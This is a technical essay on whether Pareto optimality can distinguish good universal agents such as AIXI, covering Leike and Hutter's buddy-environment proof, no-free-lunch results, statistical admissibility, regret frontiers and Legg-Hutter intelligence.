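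The infinite lifetime is essential because the value of continuing may take a very long time to fall below w_μ, and an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps may never reach that point. Leike and Hutter note that only finitely many policies differ within the first m steps. The best of them is a finite table of actions, so some program contains it, even if nobody can tell which one. A Bayes-optimal policy for a single fixed lifetime is therefore computable.

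A computable policy may still come close to the highest value, since w_μ can be tiny. How close depends on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that, for some machines, no computable policy stays within a certain fixed margin of the highest value after every history.

### How the theorem is cited

Researchers have cited Hutter's theorem as evidence for AIXI both before and after Leike and Hutter's result. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) counts it among the "important results" that support the claim that AIXI is universally optimal, but says these results are too weak to remove all doubt. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) puts it first in a list of senses in which AIXI is optimal.

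In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues listed Pareto optimality among "a few nice properties" of Bayesian agents, citing Hutter's 2002 paper, and added that AIXI has the same properties. This is correct because they assume positive weights throughout. The same appendix cites Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors* for the finding that badly chosen weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. The appendix does not mention that paper's theorem that every other policy is also Pareto optimal over AIXI's class of environments.

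## Checking whether the criterion excludes anything

In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. This includes AIXI, a policy that always takes action 1, and a policy designed to earn as little reward as possible. The criterion excludes nothing over such a class, so proving that AIXI meets it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

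### The proof

The proof assumes that some policy π′ dominates a policy π and then constructs an environment in which π earns more than π′. Suppose first that both policies are deterministic.

Since π′ dominates π, it has a higher value in at least one environment. There must therefore be a history that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions while some discount weight remains. Otherwise they would have the same value in every environment. Let h′ be a shortest such history, and let k be the next step, so that h′ contains k − 1 actions and k − 1 percepts.

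We can construct an environment μ that returns the percepts in h′ for the first k − 1 steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is π(h′), the action π takes after h′, every reward from then on is 1. After any other action, every reward is 0. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π, because it rewards π and punishes a policy that departs from it.

The two policies act alike until step k, so in μ they both arrive at h′ and earn the same rewards on the way. From step k onwards π always earns 1 and π′ always earns 0. The difference in value is

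V_μ^π − V_μ^π′ = (γ_k + γ_{k+1} + …)/Γ_1 = Γ_k/Γ_1 > 0

For example, let γ_t = 2^(−t) and suppose the policies first differ at step 3. Then Γ_3 = 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4 and Γ_1 = 1, so π's value in μ is higher than that of π′ by Γ_3/Γ_1 = 1/4. (Leike and Hutter leave out the division by Γ_1, but this does not change which policy has the higher value.) If μ belongs to the class, π′ therefore does not dominate π.

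The environment μ belongs to the class if a program can compute it. Such a program needs only the k − 1 percepts in h′ and the single action π(h′), which are a finite amount of data that can be written into it. It doesn't need π's action after any other history, so μ is computable even if π is not, and the theorem therefore covers AIXI. The earlier argument that no computable policy is optimal for AIXI's mixture worked only for computable policies, because its environment had to keep track of π forever, while μ depends on only one of π's actions. A program that computes μ exists even if nobody can tell which one it is, since identifying it would require knowing what AIXI does after h′.

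The proof makes few other assumptions. It uses rewards of 0 and 1, but any two different rewards would work, with a proportionally smaller gap. The class may contain any number of other environments, even uncountably many, because adding environments does not remove μ.

Allowing a rival policy π′ small losses in exchange for large gains elsewhere does not save the criterion either. If two policies agree for the first k − 1 steps, their values differ by at most Γ_k/Γ_1 in any environment, and in μ they differ by exactly this amount. So π′ loses at least as much in μ as it gains in any other environment.

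The stricter test, which compares values again after every history h, doesn't exclude any policy either. If π and another policy first differ at some point after h, the buddy environment for that point returns all the percepts in h. It could therefore have produced h, and π does better in it than the other policy.

### Adding buddies to the two-arm example

In the two-arm example, "always arm 1" is not Pareto optimal over the original four environments, because the policy that starts with arm 1 and switches after a 0 does better in (0,1) and no worse in the other three.

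Adding a fifth environment makes "always arm 1" Pareto optimal. In this environment, the first reward is always 0, and the second is 1 only if the agent has pulled arm 1 both times. "Always arm 1" scores 0.5 there, and so does the policy that starts with arm 1 and switches only after a 1, because it receives a 0 and stays. The other six policies score 0. A policy that dominates "always arm 1" would need to score at least 0.5 in the new environment, and the only other policy that does so does worse in (1,0). The two learning policies are still Pareto optimal, so three of the eight policies now meet the criterion.

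If the agent has three steps, this buddy is no longer enough to make "always arm 1" Pareto optimal. Suppose the buddy gives 0 at the first step and then 1 at both remaining steps if the first two pulls were of arm 1. "Always arm 1" scores 2/3 there. A rival pulls arm 1 twice and switches to arm 2 only if both pulls gave 0. In the buddy environment its second pull gives 1, so it stays with arm 1 and also scores 2/3. In (0,1) the rival scores 1/3 and "always arm 1" scores 0. The two tie in the other three environments, so the rival dominates "always arm 1".

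A second buddy gives reward 0 at the first two steps, and 1 at the third if all three pulls were of arm 1. "Always arm 1" scores 1/3 there and the rival scores 0. Once this buddy is added, no other policy dominates "always arm 1", because any policy that matches its score in the second buddy has to keep pulling arm 1 after every 0, and so gets no extra reward in (0,1).

With an infinite lifetime, no finite number of these buddies would be enough. If the last one starts to give reward after n pulls of arm 1, a rival can wait for n zeros and then switch to arm 2. It loses nothing in any of the buddies, because each has started to give reward by then, and it gains in (0,1). The class of all computable environments contains a buddy for every n, and therefore one for each of these rivals.

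### Stochastic policies

Leike extended the theorem to stochastic policies in 2016. The new version also requires less of the class, which only has to contain the environments that are computable in the strict sense and never end. Buddy environments meet both conditions.

Two stochastic policies differ after a history h′ if they give some action different probabilities. Since each policy's probabilities add up to 1, there must then be an action α to which π gives a higher probability than π′ does. The buddy environment gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes α at step k, and 0 forever otherwise. With the division by Γ_1 restored, Leike's formula for the difference in value is

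V_μ^π − V_μ^π′ = (π(α | h′) − π′(α | h′)) · p · Γ_k/Γ_1

where p is the probability that π produces h′ in μ. Suppose that π tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two actions. The rival π′ does the same, except that after one particular history of two steps it takes action 1 with probability 0.3. Each policy has a 1/4 chance of taking the two actions in that history. With γ_t = 2^(−t), the difference is 0.2 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/80.

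For this formula to hold, the buddy environment needs a small change. Leike's environment checks only the action at step k. A deterministic policy can reach that step in only one way, but a stochastic policy can take different actions and still receive the same percepts. The rival might then take α less often than π after one of these histories and more often after another, and the differences could cancel out. To prevent this, the environment can also give reward 0 forever as soon as an earlier action differs from the one in h′. Both policies are equally likely to deviate from h′ before step k, so only the difference after h′ affects the comparison.

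### A proof by averaging

Another proof, for agents with a finite lifetime, does not construct a special environment for each rival. It follows the pattern of the "no free lunch" theorems, which compare algorithms by their average performance over all problems.

Suppose every percept is just a reward of 0 or 1. A reward table gives a reward for every sequence of actions the agent could have taken so far. With two arms and two steps, these sequences are 1, 2, 11, 12, 21 and 22, where 12 means arm 1 followed by arm 2. A table has six entries, so there are 2^6 = 64 tables, each a deterministic environment. The four original environments are the tables in which the reward depends only on the latest pull. The buddy for two steps is the table with a 1 for the sequence 11 and a 0 everywhere else.

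Giving all 64 tables equal weight is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each entry. The agent never uses the same entry twice, because its action sequence grows at every step, and the entries it has used carry no information about the next one. Each reward therefore has an expected value of 1/2 whatever the agent does, so every policy's average value is also 1/2, for any discount. In the two-step example, each of the eight policies scores 0 in 16 tables, 0.5 in 32 and 1 in 16.

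If one policy dominated another over these tables, it would have a higher average. Since all the averages are equal, no policy dominates any other, so all eight are Pareto optimal. This is Hutter's proof for Bayesian agents applied to an unusual set of weights, in which all tables count equally and every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal.

The conclusion still holds if the class also contains other environments. A rival that does at least as well as π in every table must do exactly as well in every table, because the two policies have the same average over the tables. Over a finite lifetime, an environment that involves chance is equivalent to one that draws a table at random at the start, so the rival cannot do better there either. An environment that ends counts as giving reward 0 from then on. If percepts include observations, the tables list whole percepts instead of rewards, and the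 argument is the same.

The proof does not work for an infinite lifetime, because there are then infinitely many computable tables and they cannot all have the same weight. The proof with buddy environments does work for an infinite lifetime.

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for environments that are finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and requires that no machine ever return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same average value, which is the average of the possible rewards.

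The proof pairs up the machines. For any state, action and two possible rewards, every machine that gives the first reward for that state and action has a partner that gives the second and is otherwise identical. Since the state occurs at most once, the agent acts the same way in both machines until it reaches that state. All rewards are therefore equally likely at each step.

This argument requires that states never repeat. The four original two-arm environments don't meet this condition, because each is a machine with a single state and returns to it after every pull. With equal weights on these four, the learning policies have a higher average than the other six. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to exactly the same state. But people still learn, by noticing that a new situation resembles earlier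 ones.

According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of functions if and only if all the functions are equally likely and rearranging the outputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. They add that very few sets meet the second condition, and that the sets of problems people solve in practice are unlikely to meet it.

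This limits the claim that all policies do equally well on average, but not the claim that none dominates another. The proof above uses equal weights only to compare sums. Dominance does not involve weights, so the conclusion holds even if some tables are far more likely than others.

### Predictors

Pareto optimality excludes just as little for predictors if one counts their errors over a finite run. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who tries to predict each morning whether their breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible sequences of good and bad bowls, and 2^7 = 128 deterministic ways of predicting them from the bowls so far. Each method makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. All methods therefore average 1.5 errors across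 the 8 sequences, so none dominates another.

Even so, the loss bound separates good predictors from bad ones. If the oatmeal is tasty every day, a method that always predicts a bad bowl is wrong every time, while the universal predictor makes only a limited number of errors, however long the run. Both methods are Pareto optimal over a finite run, but only the universal predictor has the bound. Agents have no comparable guarantee, so Pareto optimality's failure to exclude bad methods matters more for them.

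The criterion can exclude a predictor if the loss is more than a count of errors. Suppose the umbrella example also included a raincoat, with a loss of 0.4 in any weather. The umbrella's loss is never more than 0.3, so always choosing the umbrella dominates always choosing the raincoat. This comparison holds in every environment because the problem fixes the loss for each combination of choice and outcome. A universal agent's rewards depend on the environment, and for any action some computable environment rewards it and punishes the others, so no action is worse than another in every environment.

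A long-run measure of success can even reverse the result, so that the criterion excludes everything. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) considers methods for predicting an infinite sequence of bits. One of its measures counts a method as successful on a sequence if all the method's predictions are correct from some point on. Each method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

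No such method is Pareto optimal, because another method always dominates it. Any such method fails on some sequence. A new method can predict that sequence for as long as the data agree with it, and copy the old method as soon as they don't. On every other sequence, the disagreement appears after finitely many bits, so the new method succeeds wherever the old one did, and it also succeeds on the sequence where the old one failed. The new method may make additional errors before it starts to copy the old one, but this measure ignores them. Both a count of errors over a finite run and the value of an agent at the start include them.

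### Comparing the intelligence of agents

Dominance cannot rank any two agents by intelligence. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one, so the comparison doesn't require deciding which environments matter most. But any two policies either have the same value in every environment, or each does better than the other in some environment. For example, a program that learns to play any game does not dominate one that repeats its first move forever, because some computable environment rewards exactly that repetition.

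Counting the environments in which each agent does better would not solve the problem for agents with an infinite lifetime, because each does better than the other in infinitely many. There are infinitely many ways to change the rewards in a buddy environment at a few late steps after step k so that π still does better than its rival. The same is true for the rival in its own buddy environments.

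A numerical score can rank agents, but it needs a way to weight the environments. Hibbard concludes that useful weights have to favour environments in which an agent can predict the future from the past. One might also require that a score never rank a dominated agent above the one that dominates it. Over all computable environments, no agent dominates another, so every score meets this requirement and dominance doesn't help in choosing among them.

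### What the theorem leaves open

If no policy dominates another, any preference between two policies involves a trade-off between environments, but the theorem does not show that all policies are equally good. In the two-step example with one buddy, the policy that starts with arm 1 and switches after a 0 scores 0.5 more than "always arm 1" in (0,1) and 0.5 less in the buddy. The two tie in the other three environments, so the switching policy is better on average exactly when (0,1) has more weight than the buddy. Someone who considers the buddy far-fetched has a good reason to prefer the switching policy, even though both are Pareto optimal.

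Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point about the no-free-lunch theorems. They reject the common reading that all learning algorithms are equivalent, because it depends on giving all possible situations equal probability. They argue that this choice is unjustified and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all reward tables have equal weight, past rewards don't help predict the next one, so a policy gains nothing by learning from them.

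*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the no-free-lunch theorems treat arbitrarily complex environments as no less likely than simple ones. It recommends Occam's razor and a general bias towards structured environments instead. This is a reason to reject equal weights, but it does not make Pareto optimality more selective, because dominance does not depend on how likely an environment is. Some buddy environments are also very simple. For example, a short program can specify one that gives no reward until the agent has pulled arm 1 a thousand times in a row.

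Since Leike and Hutter's proof, researchers have mostly given up on Pareto optimality as a criterion for universal agents, and nobody seems to have argued that meeting it over all computable environments is an achievement. Leike writes that the proof disqualifies it as a useful notion of optimality in general reinforcement learning. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, divides the proposed criteria into those too strong for any agent to achieve and those "too weak to be useful", and gives Pareto optimality as the example of the second kind.

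The closest thing to a defence of the criterion is Hutter's 2002 remark that Pareto optimality is a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. The theorem does not contradict this, but every policy meets the condition, so it rules none out.

A better defence is that the criterion can be selective over other classes, as it was in the original two-arm example. This defence works only for classes that leave out enough buddy environments, which is hard to do. Leike and Hutter point out that each buddy needs only finitely many internal states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal over classes much smaller than AIXI's.

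## Choosing a smaller class or comparing guarantees

In 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* suggested starting with restricted classes of environments when looking for bounds on an agent's value. Restricting the class can also make Pareto optimality rule out some agents, but many natural restrictions leave the buddy environments in the class.

### Limits on memory

A buddy that checks the agent's action at step k needs only k + 2 internal states: one for each step up to k, one that gives reward 1 forever and one that gives reward 0 forever. The class of all environments with finitely many states therefore contains every buddy, so Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to that class too.

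A fixed limit on the number of states does help if the environments are deterministic. Suppose the class contains all deterministic environments with at most N states, and arm 1 gives 0 on each of the first N pulls. By then the environment has been through every state it can reach while the agent keeps pulling arm 1, so arm 1 will keep giving 0 forever. A policy that then switches to arm 2, and otherwise stays with arm 1, never earns less than "always arm 1" and sometimes earns more. The class excludes the buddies that would have prevented this, because they need more than N states.

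### Arms that pay at random

If N is 1, each arm gives a constant reward. When that reward is either 0 or 1, as in the original example, "always arm 1" is not Pareto optimal. If the constants can be any fractions strictly between 0 and 1, even one pull of arm 2 may give less reward than arm 1 would have, so "always arm 1" is Pareto optimal.

The same happens if the arms pay 0 or 1 at random. Suppose each pull independently pays 1 with probability p on arm 1 and q on arm 2, where p and q can be any fractions strictly between 0 and 1. These environments, known as bandits, have a single state and contain no buddies, yet no policy dominates "always arm 1".

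To prove this, take any policy π′ whose value differs from that of "always arm 1" in some environment. In that environment, π′ must have a positive probability of pulling arm 2 at some step k with γ_k > 0. It does so after a finite sequence of 0s and 1s as rewards, and this sequence has positive probability in every environment of the class. So π′ also pulls arm 2 at step k with some probability c > 0 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. That pull lowers the expected reward at step k by 0.8, and no other pull can make up the difference, because neither arm has an expected reward above 0.9. The value of π′ in this environment is therefore lower than that of "always arm 1" by at least 0.8 · c · γ_k/Γ_1, so π′ does not dominate "always arm 1".

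Even a tiny expected loss can prevent dominance. Suppose a rival pulls arm 1 twenty times and switches permanently to arm 2 if all twenty pulls gave 0. When p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this switch happens with probability 10^(−20), so the rival's expected loss over 1,000 steps is less than 10^(−17). When p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, its expected gain is about 785. Almost anyone would accept this trade, but the rival still doesn't dominate because it does slightly worse in the first case.

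The criterion still excludes some policies over this class. With two steps, an agent that pulls arm 1 and then arm 2 has an average reward of (p + q)/2. A rival tosses a coin to choose the first arm, then stays after a 1 and switches after a 0. The rival's average reward is higher by (p − q)²/4, which is positive unless the arms are equally good. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the rival averages 0.66 and the first agent averages 0.5.

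So excluding the buddy environments is necessary but may not be enough. Bandits are ergodic, so no mistake is permanent, and a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing learns to act optimally in them. But Pareto optimality does not distinguish that agent from one that never tries arm 2.

### Admissibility in statistics

Statisticians face the same problem with admissibility. Suppose the task is to estimate an unknown mean from one observation with normally distributed noise, under squared-error loss. An estimator that always answers 3 is admissible. It has no loss when the true mean is 3, so a rival that dominated it would also have to answer 3 with certainty in that case. But any range of observations that has positive probability when the mean is 3 also has positive probability under every other mean, so the rival would have to answer 3 with certainty whatever the mean, and would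 do no better.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) gives a related example, in which an estimator that always returns 0 is admissible although no ordinary prior makes it Bayes-optimal. The complete class theorem does not apply, because the expected loss does not vary continuously with the unknown parameter.

Yet admissibility can also exclude a method that seems sensible. Suppose we observe each of d unknown means once, with independent noise of variance 1. The usual estimate of each mean is its observation. As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes, the expected total squared error is d, whatever the true means are. According to *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012), statisticians had firmly conjectured that this estimate was admissible for any number of means. In 1956, Charles Stein proved that it is admissible only when d is 1 or 2.

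For three or more means, the James–Stein estimator does better. It multiplies every observation by

1 − (d − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared observations.

If the observations are 1, 2 and 3, S is 14 and the estimates are about 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. Shrinking helps because noise adds d to the expected sum of squares, so the observations tend to be further from zero than the true means are. When there are ten true means and all are zero, shrinking reduces the expected total error from 10 to 2. The advantage gets smaller as the true means move away from zero, but never disappears.

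Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi point out that the James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible. If S is less than d − 2, the multiplier is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. Replacing the multiplier with zero in those cases gives a lower expected loss.

*Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) argues that Stein's result discredits admissibility under this loss function rather than the usual estimate. The loss adds up errors in means that may be unrelated, so a lower total can hide a larger error in the one mean that someone cares about. This is a fair objection to using the total, but for anyone who does care about the total, Stein's estimator is better on average whatever the true means are.

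The criterion is informative here because the noise has the same known distribution whatever the true means are, so no environment can make the penalty for shrinking arbitrarily large. But always answering 3 is admissible while the usual estimate is not, so admissibility is not a measure of quality.

### Adding tests until nothing is dominated

On a finite set of tests, dominance becomes rarer as the number of tests grows. Suppose 100 policies receive independent random scores, with no ties. On a single test, only the best policy is undominated. With two tests, the policy ranked u-th on the first test is undominated if it has the highest second score among the top u, which has probability 1/u. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

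Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give a formula that extends this calculation to any number of tests. If E_k(u) is the expected number of undominated policies among u policies on k tests, then

E_k(n) = E_{k−1}(1)/1 + E_{k−1}(2)/2 + … + E_{k−1}(n)/n

For 100 policies, this gives:

| Number of tests | Expected number of undominated policies |
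|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

If scores are pure noise, one policy beats another on all k tests with probability 2^(−k). 100 policies form 9,900 ordered pairs, so with 13 tests the expected number of pairs in which one policy dominates the other is about 1.2. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that the transition from some dominance to none occurs at about 2.885 · ln n tests for n policies, which is 13.3 for n = 100. With many more tests than this, probably no policy dominates any other, even though the scores are random.

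Real benchmark scores are far from independent, because a model that does well on one usually does well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. Dominance can therefore remain informative for more benchmarks than the table suggests.

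*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared code written by 13 language models on running time, energy use and peak memory. If the three scores were independent, about six of the 13 models would be undominated. Two were undominated on one set of problems and three on the other, and only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was undominated on both. Running time and energy use were almost perfectly correlated, and memory use hardly differed between models, so the three measures gave little more information than one.

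Rua and colleagues count a difference as a tie unless it is statistically significant. This prevents noise from deciding the result, but it can also leave a model undominated only because there is little data on it. One of the three undominated models solved only 22 of 70 tasks, too few for the tests to distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra.

In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) exclude a model only if another is strictly better on every objective. They argue that someone who cares about only one objective has no reason to reject a model that ties for first on it. In human comparisons of answers on code, mathematics and following instructions, they found three undominated models.

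The undominated models are a useful shortlist if the benchmarks were chosen in advance. But a developer can always put a model on the list by adding a benchmark on which it alone scores highest, just as a buddy environment makes an agent Pareto optimal.

### Comparing worst-case guarantees

Another approach is to compare a few guarantees instead of the value in every environment. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) does this for agents that choose among K arms for n steps. The arms have unknown average rewards that differ by at most 1, and each reward includes random noise. The regret relative to arm i is the expected total reward from always pulling arm i, minus the agent's expected total reward. R_i is the largest such regret over all possible average rewards, so K numbers describe the agent's guarantees.

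Lattimore asks which combinations of guarantees are possible. Up to constant factors, an agent can achieve targets B_1, …, B_K between 0 and n exactly when, for every arm i,

B_i ≥ the smaller of n and Σ_{j≠i} n/B_j

With two arms, this roughly means that B_1 · B_2 must be at least n. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that treats the arms equally can aim for a regret of 100 relative to each. To limit its regret to 10 relative to arm 1, it must accept 1,000 relative to arm 2. To limit it to 1 relative to arm 1, it must accept 10,000 relative to arm 2, which is as bad as never trying arm 2.

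This is because the agent learns about arm 2 only by pulling it. Suppose arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by a small amount ε. An agent whose regret relative to arm 1 is at most B can then pull arm 2 at most B/ε times, but it needs around 1/ε² pulls to find out whether arm 2 is worse or better by ε. If ε is well below 1/B, the limit of B/ε pulls is too low, and the agent will mostly stay with arm 1 even when arm 2 is better by ε. Its regret relative to arm 2 is then about εn, which can reach the order of n/B.

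Favouring one arm requires a larger increase in the target for at least one other when there are more arms. With ten arms and 10,000 steps, every arm can have a target of 300. Lowering one arm's target to 100 means that at least one other arm must have a target of 900 or more.

Lattimore calls the bandit result "elegant, but disappointing". The trade-off between arms is much milder if the agent sees the reward every arm would have given. For this setting, Lattimore cites a 2005 result by Hutter and Poland, in which an agent that gives each arm a prior weight ρ_i has a regret of the order of √(n · ln(1/ρ_i)). With two arms, equal weights and 10,000 steps, this expression gives about 83 for each arm. If the agent instead gives arm 1 a weight of 0.9999, it gives about 1 for arm 1 and 303 for arm 2, whereas an agent that sees only its own rewards would have to accept a regret of 10,000 for arm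 2.

The constant factors in the theorem are large. Lattimore proves that an agent can keep each regret below 252 times its target. For a target of 100 over 10,000 steps, this bound is 25,200, more than the agent could lose. Over 100 million steps, the equal target is 10,000 and the bound is 2.52 million, which rules out an agent that tosses a coin at every step, since its worst-case regret is 50 million relative to each arm.

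Lattimore also ran simulations of 5,000 steps, which show the trade-off without relying on these constants. With two arms and targets of about 17 and 292, the biased algorithm did better than a standard one when the favoured arm was best and significantly worse when it was not. With ten arms, it did better when either of the two most favoured arms was best and worse when any of the other eight was.

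Comparing guarantees still does not exclude "always arm 1", since it is the only policy with no regret relative to arm 1. But the comparison shows that this policy's regret relative to arm 2 can reach n, while an agent that treats the arms equally can keep both regrets to the order of √n. Pareto optimality by value does not measure this difference.

The guarantees can also apply to classes of environments instead of arms, so an agent doesn't have to rely entirely on a small class. *Causal Bandits* (2024) considers agents that receive an extra observation along with each reward. In "benign" environments, actions affect the reward only through this observation, so an agent can use what it learns from one action to judge the others. With 100 actions, four possible observations and 10,000 steps, an agent can aim for a regret of 1,000 in all environments, or for 200 in benign environments and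 5,000 in the rest, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

None of this helps if the class contains traps. In HeavenHell, the first action determines every later reward. A policy that starts with action 1 with probability x loses an average of (1 − x)m over m steps in the environment that rewards action 1, and xm in the one that rewards action 2. The two losses add up to m for every policy, so every policy is also Pareto optimal when policies are compared by their guarantees.

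## Weighting the environments: balanced Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence

Pareto optimality does not weigh small losses in some environments against large gains in others, which would require weights on the environments. In the 2002 paper that applied Pareto optimality to agents, Hutter also used the mixture's weights to prove a stronger result about the Bayes-optimal policy. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same weighted sum to define intelligence.

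### Balanced Pareto optimality

Give every environment ν in the class M a positive weight w_ν. A policy π is *balanced Pareto optimal* for these weights if, for every policy π′,

Σ_ν w_ν · (V_ν^π − V_ν^π′) ≥ 0

Each term is the weight of ν times the value an agent would lose in ν by switching from π to π′, so it is negative if the switch would gain value. The condition therefore means that no switch has total weighted gains greater than its total weighted losses.

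Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy π* is balanced Pareto optimal for the weights of its own mixture ξ. Since value is linear in the environment, the weighted sum of the differences V_ν^π* − V_ν^π′ over all environments ν equals V_ξ^π* − V_ξ^π′, which cannot be negative because π* has the highest value in ξ. Ordinary Pareto optimality follows, since a policy that dominated π* would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, making the sum negative.

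Balanced Pareto optimality excludes some policies that Pareto optimality allows. Take just two bandits, one whose arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and one with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. "Always arm 1" is Pareto optimal over these two because it is the best policy in the first. The earlier rival, which switches to arm 2 after twenty zeros, has a higher weighted sum unless the first bandit has about 10^20 times the weight of the second. With equal weights, "always arm 1" is therefore not balanced Pareto optimal.

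### The exchange rate between environments

Suppose that switching from π* to another policy lowers the value in only one environment, λ, and raises it in another, η. The weighted gain is at most the weighted loss, so

gain in η ≤ (w_λ / w_η) · loss in λ

With AIXI's weights, the ratio is 2^(K(η) − K(λ)). If λ has a complexity of 10 bits and η has 20, the ratio is 1,024, so a loss of 0.0005 in λ allows a gain of at most 0.512 in η. Conversely, a loss in η allows a gain in λ of at most 1/1,024 of that loss.

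The theorem therefore gives a much stronger guarantee of AIXI's performance in simple environments than in complex ones. No gain can exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. If a rival loses 0.001 in the environment of complexity 10, the bound allows it any gain in the one of complexity 20. If η has a complexity of 40, a loss of one part in a billion is enough. A rival could then earn almost the maximum in η while AIXI earns almost nothing, and do only negligibly worse than AIXI elsewhere.

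If the switch causes losses in several environments, Hutter bounds the gain in η by the largest of these losses divided by w_η. For example, a rival whose value never falls more than one billionth below AIXI's can gain at most about 0.001 in an environment of complexity 20.

The relative weights of the perilous environment and its harmless twin determine which of two policies is better. Switching from "always action 2" to "always action 1" gains 1/6 in the perilous environment and loses 1/2 in the twin. The switch increases the weighted total only if the perilous environment has more than three times the weight of the twin.

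### Legg-Hutter intelligence

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an early statement of Legg and Hutter's proposal, argues that intelligence is not the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment. An intelligent agent has to cope with a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate. Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they settled on one of their own, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can achieve its goals across a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

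Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π

Here V_ν^π stands for the achievement of goals, and the sum over all computable environments stands for the wide range of environments. Each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), so simpler environments count for more.

The original definition covers only computable environments that never end. It requires the total reward in each environment to be at most 1 instead of discounting rewards. Leike and Hutter use discounted value and AIXI's larger class of environments, which makes the measure directly comparable with the criteria above.

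Some of the earlier definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected depend on how much time or computation an agent needs. *Universal Intelligence* rejects such conditions as "either superfluous, or wrong". Its score depends only on what an agent does, so an agent that needs more computation than the universe could supply is scored the same way as any other.

### Three descriptions of one property

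For any given weights, the following statements about a policy π are equivalent:

1. π is balanced Pareto optimal.
2. π has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence.
3. π has the highest value in the mixture ξ at the start.

The second and third are equivalent because Υ(π) and V_ξ^π are equal, again by linearity. To show that the first is equivalent to them, we split the sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality into two parts, which is possible because both are finite. The result is Υ(π) − Υ(π′), which is at least 0 for every π′ exactly when no policy has a higher score than π.

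AIXI therefore has the highest intelligence and is balanced Pareto optimal, provided that the measure and AIXI use the same weights. Both properties amount to maximising the same weighted average. Leike calls the result unsurprising, since intelligence is defined as the value that AIXI maximises. An argument that AIXI really is intelligent has to show that this average is a good definition of intelligence, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

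Since the score uses only starting values, a policy that differs from AIXI only after histories it can never reach has the same score.

### What the weights add and what they cost

Unlike dominance, a weighted sum ranks every pair of policies, and it also gives the size of the difference.

The two-arm example with one buddy environment shows both the benefit and the drawback of weighting environments. In this example, "always arm 1" neither dominates nor is dominated by either of the two learning policies. The table gives each policy's score when the four original environments have equal weights and the buddy has half, the same or twice the weight of each.

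| Policy | Buddy has half the weight | Same weight | Twice the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm first, switch after a 0 | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| Always arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.444 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Either arm first, switch whatever happens | 0.444 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Arm 1, switch after a 1 | 0.389 | 0.4 | 0.417 |
| Arm 2, switch after a 1 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The first and last columns differ only in the weight of one environment. In the first column, the learning policies are the most intelligent, and "always arm 1" scores 0.056 lower. In the last column, "always arm 1" is the most intelligent, and the learning policies tie with a policy that abandons arm 1 after it yields a reward.

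The score also doesn't show how an agent performs in each environment. An agent that scores 0.01 higher than another may be slightly better in most environments, or much better in one heavily weighted environment and worse in the rest.

Someone therefore has to choose the weights, and Legg and Hutter's choice is open to dispute. It depends on the universal machine and relies on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the idea of testing decisions in a wide range of environments.

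### The range of possible scores

No agent can score 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives reward 1 and another always gives reward 0, whatever the agent does. Every policy earns the full weight of the first and nothing from the second. If both have a complexity of 20 bits, every score lies between about 0.000001 and 0.999999.

Traps narrow the range further. If the two environments of HeavenHell each have weight w, every policy, including AIXI's, earns exactly w from the pair, whereas an agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 2w.

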